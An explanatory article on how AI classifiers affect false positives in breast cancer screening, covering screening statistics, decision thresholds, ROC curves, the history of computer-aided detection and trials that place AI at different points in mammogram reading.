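# AI classifiers and false positives in cancer screening: accuracy, transfer across populations, and safety

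## False positives in cancer screening and what an AI classifier does

Cancer screening tests people who have no symptoms, to find tumours while treatment can do the most good. The most widely used imaging test is mammography, an X-ray of the breasts, which many countries offer to women every one to three years from their forties or fifties. A false positive is a screening result that sends a person without cancer for further tests. Nearly all women who attend breast screening are free of breast cancer, but some of them receive a false positive. An AI classifier is a program that has learned from past images to score new ones for signs of cancer. Supporters expect it to reduce false positives without missing more cancers. Whether it does depends as much on the screening programme as on the software, and most of the evidence comes from breast screening.

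### From the image to the biopsy

A radiologist or other trained reader examines a screening mammogram to decide whether the woman needs further tests, not to make a diagnosis. If she does, the programme recalls her, or asks her to come back. According to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*, a study of the English programme, the further tests can include a clinical examination, more mammography, ultrasound and a needle biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small sample of tissue for the laboratory. American readers grade their findings on a scale called BI-RADS, and the grade determines the next step. An unclear image leads to more imaging within weeks, a "probably benign" finding to a repeat mammogram after six months, and a highly suspicious one to a biopsy, as Winstead explains in *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After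 False-Positive Mammogram Results*.

The number of people who read each image varies by country. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* reports that most European countries use double reading, in which two readers judge each examination separately, and that this finds more cancers than a single reader does. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes the procedure. If neither reader wants a recall, the woman gets the all-clear. If they disagree, a further human review, called arbitration, decides. If both want a recall, some sites call the woman back directly and others send the case to arbitration first.

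Arbitration also removes false positives. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women screened in England between 2012 and 2014. First readers wanted to recall 9.57% of first-time attenders and 3.90% of previous attenders, and second readers wanted to recall almost as many. In the end, the programme recalled 7.52% and 3.01% of these groups, fewer than either reader alone.

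In the United States, a single radiologist typically reads each mammogram. Elmore and Lee, two American physicians whose editorial appears in Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019), say the American false-positive rate is two to three times that of some European countries. They attribute the difference partly to single reading and partly to a fragmented health system.

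### One round of screening in numbers

Suppose 10,000 women attend a screening round and 80 of them have breast cancer. The readers flag 60 of the 80, which gives a sensitivity (the share of people with cancer whom the test flags) of 75%. They clear 97% of the 9,920 women without cancer, and this share is the specificity. The remaining 3%, about 298 women, are the false positives.

The programme therefore recalls 358 women, a recall rate of 3.6%, and 60 of them have cancer. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of recalled people who have cancer, is 60/358, or 17%. The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 people screened, is 6. The other 20 women with cancer receive a clear result. Some of their tumours will cause symptoms and be diagnosed before the next screen is due; these are called interval cancers. The rest will remain undetected until the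 next round.

Now raise the specificity by one percentage point, to 98%, and leave everything else alone. False positives fall from about 298 to about 198, and the PPV rises to 23%. A change that looks trivial on paper spares a third of the women who would have had a needless recall. The reason is that healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 124 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more recalls than all the cancers put together. In symbols, with *p* for the share of women who have cancer,

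PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is below 1%, the second term in the denominator dominates. Raising sensitivity from 75% to 85% at the original specificity would find eight more cancers, which matters a great deal to those women, but would raise the PPV only from 17% to 19%.

Results from real programmes fall both above and below those in the example. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* gives the results of 799,747 repeat screens in the Netherlands. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* includes a German comparison group whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) gives US national benchmarks for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The table shows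 all these results per 10,000 screens, rounded.

| Per 10,000 screens | Recalled | Cancers found | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, specificity 97% | 358 | 60 | 298 | 17% |
| Example, specificity 98% | 258 | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Netherlands, repeat screens, 1999–2019 | 197 | 62 | 136 | 31% |
| Germany, double reading without AI, 2021–2023 | 383 | 57 | 326 | 15% |
| United States, tomosynthesis | 830 | 58 | 772 | 7% |

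The three countries find nearly the same number of cancers per 10,000 screens, but the American figure for false positives is more than five times the Dutch one. This suggests that much of the false-positive burden comes from how a programme reads X-rays and decides whom to recall, and less from the images. It does not prove that American radiologists could recall as few women as Dutch radiologists do without missing cancers, because the women screened in each country differ in age, in how often they attend and in how many have cancer.

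In the Dutch data, 1.6 women per 1,000 received a diagnosis of interval cancer after repeat screens. Reviewers who re-examined the earlier mammograms judged that the readers should have referred about 24% of these women. For the rest, a better reader of the same image might have made no difference.

### What false positives cost

A woman who is screened regularly has a higher chance of ever getting a false positive than the rate per round suggests. If her chance is 6.8% at each annual screen, and the screens are independent, her chance of at least one false positive over ten screens is 1 − (1 − 0.068)^10, or about 50%.

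The measured figure is almost the same. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analysed almost three million examinations of 903,495 women from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American registries that links mammograms to cancer diagnoses. They counted a recall as a false positive if no breast cancer diagnosis followed within a year and before the next screen. Over ten years of annual screening, 49.6% of women could expect at least one false-positive recall with tomosynthesis and 56.3% with ordinary digital mammography. With screening every two years, the figures were 35.7% and 38.1%. The analysis left out each woman's first mammogram, which is more likely to produce a false positive than later ones, so the probability for a woman starting screening is somewhat higher.

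Individual risk varies widely around these averages. Among women in their forties who had annual tomosynthesis, Ho and colleagues estimated a ten-year chance of a false positive of 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. Dense tissue shows up white on a mammogram, as tumours do. European programmes, which recall women less often and mostly start screening them later, produce far fewer false positives. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* estimates about 15 false positives for every 100 women in Norway who start screening at 50 and continue to 69.

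Most false positives end with more imaging, though in the consortium's data roughly one in seven led to a biopsy recommendation. Over ten years of annual screening, 11.2% of women screened with tomosynthesis and 11.7% of those screened with digital mammography received such a recommendation, according to Allegretto's *DBT leads to fewer false-positive results than mammography*, which reports on the same research. Tomosynthesis therefore spared about seven women in a hundred a recall but only about one in two hundred a biopsy recommendation. AI software could likewise remove the easy false positives and leave those that lead to biopsies. Needle biopsies are generally safe, but open surgical biopsies carry infection rates of 4–6% and haematoma rates of 2–10%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

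The evidence on anxiety is mixed, but researchers agree about the short term. *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that distress rose for two to four weeks after a test, most clearly after a false positive or an unclear result, and found no lasting effect. *The half-painted picture* describes a lung cancer study of 2,812 people in which those with false positives were no more anxious than others at one month or six months.

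Danish researchers disagree about the long-term effects. Brodersen and Siersma, in *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (2013), followed women for three years using a questionnaire designed for breast screening, because they thought general questionnaires missed the effects. The medical news site Healio (2013) reported that six months after the all-clear, women with false positives had changes in inner calmness and outlook on life as large as those of women with cancer, and that at three years they were still worse off than women with normal results. A later Danish study, *Long term psychosocial consequences of false positive screening*, assessed 1,170 women after 12 to 14 years. Those with false positives scored worse on average on all 14 scales, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. A few weeks of distress are common. Some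 women probably have lasting effects, but these are small on average, and general questionnaires may well miss them.

Ong and Mandl (2015), in *National expenditure for false-positive mammograms and breast cancer overdiagnoses*, used insurance records of 702,154 American women aged 40 to 59 to calculate that a false positive cost an average of $852 in the following year. At that price, the hundred additional false positives at 97% rather than 98% specificity in the worked example cost about $85,000 per 10,000 women screened. They estimated the national cost at $4 billion a year, including the cost of overdiagnosis, the detection of real cancers that would never have caused harm. Wang and colleagues attribute $2.8 billion of that total to false positives.

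Women have paid some of that bill themselves. In *Patient Cost-Sharing and Utilization of Breast Cancer Diagnostic Imaging*, Hughes, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) found that among 230,845 insured women who had a mammogram in 2016, those whose plans charged more out of pocket had fewer follow-up tests, and a recall only helps a woman who can afford those tests. Pushkin (2026) notes in *Insurance Coverage Updates* that since January 2026, health plans that comply with the Affordable Care Act have had to cover such follow-up imaging for women at average risk.

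The least obvious harm of false positives is that some women stop coming for screening. Miglioretti and colleagues, in *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024), tracked 3.5 million American mammograms. After a correct all-clear, 76.9% of women returned within 30 months. A false positive that needed only extra imaging lowered this rate by 1.9 percentage points, a biopsy recommendation by 10.0, and a recommendation to come back in six months by 15.9. Winstead reports that the researchers had expected biopsy to deter women most, but months of waiting deterred more. Among Asian and Hispanic women, the six-month recommendation lowered the return rate by 20 to 25 points.

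Some of those women may have gone to clinics outside the consortium, and *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* notes that studies elsewhere conflict. Wang and colleagues cite population data showing a relative decline in attendance of only 3%. Still, these women have more reason than most to keep attending screening, because *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found that women with a false positive had a raised risk of breast cancer for up to 20 years afterwards.

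### How a classifier scores an examination

A standard mammography examination consists of four images, two of each breast. A computer represents each image as a grid of several million numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Most current classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the results, so that it responds strongly to one local pattern, such as a bright speck or an edge. Each later layer of filters works on the output of the previous layer and detects larger, more specific patterns, such as a cluster of specks or lines radiating from a dense centre. The network then gives each region a score, often between 0 and 1, for how much that region resembles the cancers in the training data.

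The last step turns the region scores into one score for the examination. The simplest rule is to use the highest, so regions scoring 0.04, 0.11 and 0.83 give an examination score of 0.83. Other designs learn how to combine the regions, and can give weight to a spot that appears in both views of a breast or in only one breast. Commercial products often combine several networks, as does the DeepHealth system in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*. The reader usually sees the score and marks on the suspicious areas.

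Developers set the filter weights by training the network on past examinations with known outcomes. They label each examination as cancer, usually from a biopsy, or as healthy, usually because the woman remained free of cancer for some time afterwards. In some collections, radiologists have also outlined the tumours. The network scores each examination, and a formula penalises the error. For a score *s*, the penalty is usually −log(*s*) for a cancer and −log(1 − *s*) for a healthy examination. A cancer scored 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and one scored 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 4.6. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of examinations.

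The weights reflect the scanners and the women in the training data, so the DeepHealth developers used data from several countries, many centres and equipment from different manufacturers. Cancers are so rare in screening that developers commonly add extra cancer cases to the training data. This inflates the scores unless they correct for it, so a score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance of cancer. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as "recall".

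A classifier of this kind looks for cancer that is already in the breast, whereas a risk model estimates a woman's chance of developing it over the coming years. The estimate is based on information such as her age, family history, genes and breast density, and sometimes on the mammogram itself. The risk model's training labels are later diagnoses, including those of women who had no tumour when the image was taken. A high risk estimate is a reason for more frequent screening or an additional type of scan, and finding no cancer that year does not make the estimate wrong.

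In practice, it can be hard to tell a false positive from an early detection. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, ran detection software on mammograms taken when 204 women were diagnosed with breast cancer and on the same women's earlier mammograms. On review, radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 137 of the earlier cases, faint signs in 33 and a missed cancer in 34. The software's sensitivity was 67.2% on the earlier images and 84.7% on those taken at diagnosis. It therefore flagged many breasts in which experts saw nothing, even in hindsight. The study is small, and because every woman in it had cancer, it does not show how often the software would flag women who stay healthy.

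### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

American radiologists previously used computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for them to check. It relied largely on features that engineers had specified, such as the brightness and shape of calcium specks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested the software with 19 radiologists. CAD put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases. With its help, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32%. They also recalled 24% of the cancer-free cases, up from 17%, and all 19 recalled more.

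The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998 based on promising results on selected test images. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. No large study of ordinary practice had yet shown that it helped.

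The first large results for CAD were bad. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 clinics in three states installed it. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%, while their cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Defenders could reply that this was old software, used on film images by radiologists who were still learning how to use it.

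Lehman and colleagues answered that reply with a study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. This time false positives did not surge, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. CAD did not improve detection either. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Lehman and colleagues attributed the marks' limited use to how many were false. Even if CAD revealed one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, the most optimistic assumption, the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. By then the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on the technology. In a commentary on MDedge, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, called on Congress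 to end Medicare coverage and to hold back broad spending on new medical technologies until large studies show that they work in practice.

These were observational comparisons, and the clinics that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. But neither of two large data sets showed a benefit from CAD in everyday use.

### The argument for AI in five premises

Modern classifiers are far better than CAD was at telling a cancer from a harmless speck, which is the main reason to expect a different outcome. But this improvement is not enough to show that a programme can use AI to spare healthy people further tests without missing more cancers. That claim depends on five premises, all of which must hold in the programme concerned.

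1. **The classifier separates cancer from benign findings well enough.** Given past images with known outcomes, it must score cancers above healthy examinations reliably enough to compete with trained readers. The answer depends partly on how a study decides who had cancer.

2. **Its use in reading lowers false positives without losing cancers.** This is a claim about readers and software working together on ordinary screening days. CAD had good results on selected images and still failed here.

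3. **This holds on other equipment.** A hospital may use a different make of scanner from those in the training data, or its supplier may update the image processing, and the same breast then produces different numbers.

4. **It holds for other people.** The consortium's figures on age and breast density show how unevenly false positives fall even without AI. A good average could conceal a group for whom the software does worse.

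5. **Human readers and programme checks catch its errors.** Nearly every proposal keeps a person somewhere in the process as a safeguard, which presumes that the person can still disagree with the machine. The record of CAD gives some reason for doubt. Among the 107 radiologists in the data of Lehman and colleagues who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, but they point to an earlier reader study with a similar pattern, in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion when the software had left it unmarked.

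## The decision threshold and the place of AI in image reading

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the decision threshold someone chooses. A person usually makes the final decision, so the number of healthy women sent for further tests also depends on where in the reading process the classifier's score is used. The same product can therefore reduce recalls of healthy women at one clinic and increase them at another.

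### One model, two thresholds

The table compares two thresholds in a hypothetical case where a model alone decides whom to recall from the same 10,000 women as before, 80 of whom have breast cancer.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 354 | 1,060 |
| Cancers found | 56 | 68 |
| Cancers missed | 24 | 12 |
| False positives | 298 | 992 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
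| Specificity | 97% | 90% |
| PPV | 16% | 6% |

Both columns show the same model at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold halves the number of missed cancers but triples the number of recalls. It detects 12 more cancers, with about 58 additional false positives for each one. A screening programme has to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, because training the model further cannot settle the question.

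Results for real software vary just as widely. In a study that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes, radiologists recalled 7.2% of women who had digital mammography. The software would have recalled 14% if only its "elevated" risk category counted as a recall, and 41.8% if the "intermediate" category counted too. Of the women it cleared, 99.8% to 99.9% were free of cancer, about the same as for the radiologists. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because cancer is so rare that a clinic in the worked example could recall nobody and still be right about 99.2% of its women.

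### The ROC curve and AUC

Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate (one minus the specificity). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the sensitivity up the side. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody, and ends in the top right, where the model flags everybody. A model that scored women at random would follow the diagonal between the two corners. The curve in the example rises much faster, reaching 70% sensitivity at a 3% false-positive rate and 85% at 10%.

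Radiologists have no adjustable threshold, so their results appear as a single point on the same graph. One chart from RSNA plots double reading as a point beside a model's curve. If the point lies above the curve, the model alone cannot match the radiologists at any threshold.

The steepness of the curve gives the price of each additional cancer. Between the two thresholds in the example, sensitivity rises by 15 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 7, a slope of about 2.1. With *p* again for the share of women who have cancer,

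additional false positives per additional cancer = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) / slope.

There are 124 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so a slope of 2.14 means 124 divided by 2.14, or 58, false positives for each additional cancer found, as before. A programme that will accept at most 30 false positives per additional cancer should stop lowering the threshold when the slope falls to about 4. Where cancer is twice as common, the same step along the same curve produces half as many false positives per additional cancer. A threshold that suits one population may therefore be a poor choice for another, even if the model works equally well in both.

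Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, joining the known points of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.90, which means the woman with cancer would score higher in about 90% of such pairs.

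AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, halving them all leaves the AUC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.8 then flags nobody. AUC is therefore useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it can't be used to predict how many women a clinic will recall.

The AUC also depends mostly on thresholds that no screening programme would choose. In the example, 93% of the area lies to the right of the 10% false-positive mark. Suppose a second model has a sensitivity of 55% at a 3% false-positive rate and 87% at a 10% rate. Its AUC is also 0.90, but with the same 298 false positives it finds 44 cancers instead of 56.

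### Who sets the threshold

Manufacturers may supply a choice of preset thresholds. The maker of Mia, a commercial system that researchers tested in Aberdeen, offers six. These need checking against local examinations with known outcomes before live use.

A second method is to fix the share of examinations that the software will flag and set the score threshold to match. Norwegian researchers did this when they compared two models on nearly 130,000 past examinations, according to RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads*. They flagged the top 11.1% because radiologists had sent that share to a consensus meeting. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, which covers just over a million Norwegian examinations, the top 3% of scores alone contained more than 80% of the cancers that screening had found, not counting interval cancers.

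Staffing can also determine the threshold. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng et al., 2023) describes a Hungarian service in which the software flagged about 11% of examinations for another look during two pilots. Before routine use, the service raised the threshold to suit its capacity, and the share fell to 7.4%. A threshold chosen at one site does not always suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a London deployment that switched to a stricter threshold partway through.

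*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a meta-analysis, compares recall rates with and without AI in six studies. The rate with AI ranged from 0.79 to 1.13 times the rate without it, and the pooled ratio of 0.95 was compatible with no change. The meta-analysis attributes the spread to the threshold and to how programmes settle disagreements, not to the algorithm. It also calls the reduction in workload "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". But the programmes also differed in their software, readers and patients, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause. Better evidence comes from studies that tested one product in several positions in the reading process, using the same women's mammograms.

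### Support for the reader

In the simplest arrangement, the one used with CAD, a radiologist reads the examination with the software's score and marks on the screen and makes the decision. The software can remove false positives or add them. A low score may reassure a radiologist who was inclined to recall a woman for a harmless shadow, and a mark may prompt a recall that would not otherwise have happened. The number of readings stays the same, although each may take less time.

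In practice the two effects may cancel out, or the readers may not change how they read. Allegretto reports that Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine tested an AI tool with radiologists who read alone. Their study, published in March 2026, found no significant change in cancer detection or recall.

### AI as the second reader

In a double-reading programme, the software can replace one of the two radiologists, while a human arbitrator still settles disagreements. False positives fall if the software flags fewer healthy women than the radiologist it replaces, but can rise if it flags more, unless the arbitrators dismiss the extra flags. Radiologists are spared nearly half of the programme's readings, though additional arbitration offsets some of the time saved.

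Studies on past images have mostly found that AI can take over some of the reading. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) simulated using AI as one of the two readers on 275,900 mammograms. Recall was no worse than with two radiologists, within a margin set in advance, and the workload fell by 30% to 44.8%. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) simulated five arrangements for Australia. AI alone could not match the programme's several readers, but using it as the second reader, or letting it decide only the cases in which it had high confidence, reduced the number of women sent for further tests by 4.6% to 10.9%.

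In a smaller study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography*, sensitivity rose by 7.6% and 71% of the scans no longer needed a second human reader, but specificity fell by 3.4%. Among the 9,920 healthy women in the worked example, a fall of that size would add more than 300 false positives, about twice as many as before.

Simulations of this kind have to assume what an arbitrator would have decided when the software flags a woman whom both original radiologists cleared, because no arbitrator ever looked at her images. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* avoided this assumption by having 22 readers arbitrate. In November 2026, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) launched a far larger trial that pairs one radiologist with AI and covers 700,000 women, according to What's Up Doc's *Dépistage du cancer du sein* (2026).

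### Triage to one reader or two

In triage, the software scores each examination before radiologists read it. Examinations with low scores go to one radiologist and those with high scores go to two. The Swedish randomised trial MASAI used this method and also showed radiologists the software's findings, ecancer reports. A Norwegian trial of 150,000 women, which began in November 2024, uses two thresholds on a scale from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 7, and two read those that score 8 to 10. Anything above 9.8 goes to a consensus meeting by default, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*.

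Triage mainly saves work. If a share *q* of examinations has one reader instead of two, total readings fall by *q*/2, so single reading for 70% of women cuts readings by 35%. Triage can also remove false positives that only the second reader would have caused, though a rule that sends very high scores straight to a consensus meeting can add some.

Moshina and colleagues (2026) proposed a bolder version for tomosynthesis, in which only high-risk examinations get a second reading. They tested the software on 30,724 past examinations from the Norwegian programme. Its AUC was 0.93 for cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, and adding the woman's earlier images made no significant difference. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) wrote that this approach would reduce human reading by about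 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

Replacing double reading with single reading saves at most half of all readings, so the 70% saving means either that no radiologist would read the low-risk examinations or that the figure counts only second readings. A radiologist who reads these examinations will find many of the 2.7% of cancers that would otherwise be missed until symptoms or the next screen reveal them.

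A large percentage cut in screen-reading would also free few radiologists. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, reading Norway's roughly 247,000 screening examinations in 2024 took 6.5 full-time radiologists, or 9% of the working time at the country's breast centres. Cutting that by 70% would free the equivalent of four or five full-time radiologists.

France uses an unusual form of double reading that makes the effect of triage easier to see. A second radiologist reads only the examinations that the first called normal or benign, so the second reading can add recalls but never cancel them. Tourasse and colleagues (2026) ran software on 55,589 such examinations from women aged 50 to 74. MedPath, a trial registry, lists six centres and examinations from 2015 to 2019.

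The software classed 76.6% of the examinations as low risk. *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports 183 additional recalls, 12 of which led to a cancer diagnosis, only one of them in the low-risk group. These recalls more likely came from the second radiologists than from the software, which Murphy credits, because the software only scored old images. If so, dropping the second reading for low-risk women would have avoided 77% of second readings and missed one cancer in about 42,600 examinations. It would also have prevented the recall of any low-risk women among the 171 false positives.

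### Ruling out low scores

A programme can go further and have no human read the low-scoring examinations. This could remove a large share of false positives, because no radiologist could recall a healthy woman whose score is low. But a radiologist might also have noticed a cancer that the software missed.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes a simulation in which software cleared the exams it scored lowest, recalled those it scored highest and left the rest to radiologists. False positives fell by 25.1% and workload by 62.6%, while sensitivity was not meaningfully worse. Health Imaging's *AI drops DBT workloads for radiologists by 40% while also reducing recalls* reports an earlier tomosynthesis simulation, covering more than 4,300 women, in which recalls fell by almost 25% with nearly the same sensitivity.

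The choice of threshold matters most when AI rules out examinations without a radiologist reading them. In the worked example, ruling out every score below 0.5 would leave 8,940 examinations unread, including those of 12 women with cancer. Radiologists would have missed some of these cancers anyway, so the number missed because of AI would be less than 12. A programme can measure that number only by continuing to read a sample of the ruled-out examinations or by waiting for interval cancers.

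One alternative is to set the threshold on the software's certainty instead of its score. RSNA describes a model that estimates the certainty of each result and passes the uncertain ones to human readers. It classed 38% of examinations as certain. Cancer was about as common among these as among the rest (9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000), so a programme that let the software decide every certain case would also let it recall women.

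### An extra read after a negative result

The cautious arrangement leaves routine reading unchanged and adds a step after it. If the radiologists clear a woman but the software flags her, human reviewers look at her images again. This extra read adds work. It can find missed cancers but cannot remove false positives, because every woman the radiologists wanted to recall still goes for tests.

Hospitals have tried this on real patients in the Hungarian service of Ng and colleagues and in GEMINI, an Aberdeen study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). In the German programme, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues sent every examination with the top risk score to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had cleared it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

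| | Hungary | Aberdeen | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 28,811 | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Additional reviews | 2,606 | 1,345 | 861 |
| Additional recalls | 70 | 55 | 149 |
| Additional cancers | 24 | 11 | 10 |
| False positives per additional cancer | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The German software added the smallest share of reviews but the most recalls. The German consensus conference recalled 17% of the women the software added, compared with 4% in Aberdeen and 3% in Hungary. Human reviewers therefore influenced the number of false positives at least as much as the threshold did. Cancer was also about twice as common among the Hungarian women as among the German women, which makes any recall in Hungary more likely to find cancer.

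The value of finding the additional cancers is less clear than their number. In Germany, nine of the ten additional cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a comparatively low-risk, hormone-sensitive type. The software missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type, which lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target.

Lehnen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the same software, at the same threshold, had replaced one of the radiologists. Double reading without AI led to 689 recalls and found 105 cancers. Adding the software as a third reader led to 838 recalls and found 115 cancers, while replacing one radiologist with it would have led to 704 recalls and found 110 cancers. Compared with using the software as a third reader, replacing a radiologist would have avoided 129 of the 139 additional false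 positives but missed 5 of the 10 additional cancers.

### Seventeen workflows in Aberdeen

GEMINI made the most extensive comparison of this kind. De Vries and colleagues ran the Mia software alongside routine screening in north-east Scotland from February to October 2023. Readers did their usual double reading and arbitration without seeing its output. The analysis covers the 10,889 women whose images the software could process. The researchers used four thresholds, numbered from 1 (most specific) to 4 (most sensitive), and specified all 17 workflows before collecting any data.

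Only the extra-read workflow was used live, at threshold 2. The software flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared, and two or three senior readers reviewed each case with the suspicious areas outlined on the image. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. The most common reason for not recalling a woman, given in 54% of these cases, was that an earlier mammogram looked much the same. This version of Mia could not use earlier images, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that adding this ability would save reviewers time. The Norwegian tomosynthesis result is a reason for caution about this suggestion, since earlier images did not improve the AUC in that study.

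The researchers calculated the results of the other workflows from the stored scores. Two rules matter most. Under the first, the software replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's, either "recall" or "no recall". Under the second, it replaces the second reader only when both results are "no recall". The researchers' main workflow combined the second rule, at threshold 3, with the live extra read. The table gives changes relative to routine double reading.

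| Workflow | How tested | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra read, threshold 2 | Live | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra read, threshold 1 | Simulated | +10 | +9.3% | +4% |
| Software replaces second reader on any match, threshold 1 | Simulated | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Software replaces second reader on "no recall" only, threshold 3 | Simulated | 0 | −12.2% | −37% |
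| Main workflow: "no recall" rule plus extra read | Part live, part simulated | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

The fourth row has the fewest false positives of the results that keep every cancer found by routine reading. This is because when the first reader and the software both clear a woman, she gets her result at once, and the second reader can't raise a false alarm. Also skipping the second reader when both say "recall" saves more work, but it lets through some false positives that a second reader would have questioned.

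The main workflow raised cancer detection by 10.4%, or one additional cancer per 1,000 women. Recalls were nearly unchanged, but only because a simulated reduction offset a real increase. Routine reading recalled about 484 women, and the extra read, which real patients went through, added 55. The simulated rule would have spared about 59 of the women recalled by routine reading, none with a cancer that routine screening had found.

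The simulation assumes that first readers would work as before once they knew that software had replaced their colleague, but they might become more or less careful. The 31% saving also assumes that one person does each extra review. With three people, as sometimes happened in the live study, the saving drops to 19%. The researchers do not yet have the three-year follow-up for interval cancers, so "every cancer" means every cancer that screening found. The 11 additional cancers are a small number, although the main result held when the researchers recalculated it with nine.

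Staff of Mia's manufacturer were among the authors, but the company had no access to the workspace where the other authors did the analysis. The results come from one product in one region. This makes it easier to compare different uses of the software in image reading, because the women, the readers and the model were the same throughout. The effect on recalls ranged from a fall of at least 12% to a rise of 12%, depending on where the software was used in the reading process.

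### Help at arbitration

The last point at which the software can be used is the consensus meeting, where readers decide which suspicious findings justify a recall. Every woman discussed there might already be recalled, so each recall the software prevents either avoids a false positive or misses a cancer. The software can add a false positive only if it leads readers to recall a woman they would otherwise have cleared.

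*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021), an older study, examines this most closely. It covered 2,257 women whom a screening unit in Münster, Germany, had recalled between 2011 and 2013 after double reading and a consensus meeting. The women had 2,289 benign and 295 malignant findings. The researchers ran a commercial system, Transpara, on the original mammograms and checked its score at the exact spot that had concerned the readers.

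They then asked what would have happened if the readers had dropped every finding for which the software displayed no score. This rule would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, or roughly 600, and raised the PPV from 12.8% to 16.5%. It would also have cancelled the recall of 17 malignant findings, about one for every 35 false-positive recalls prevented, and lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. This was the most lenient cutoff available, so any higher one would have dropped at least as many cancers.

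The software did much better with masses (solid lumps) than with calcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can be the only sign of an early tumour. Among the 900 women with masses, the share with no false positive rose from 14.2% to 36.7%, while sensitivity fell only from 98.5% to 97.1%. Twelve of the 17 lost cancers involved calcifications. A programme could therefore use the score as a reason not to recall a mass and ignore it for calcifications, though the study did not test such a rule on new patients.

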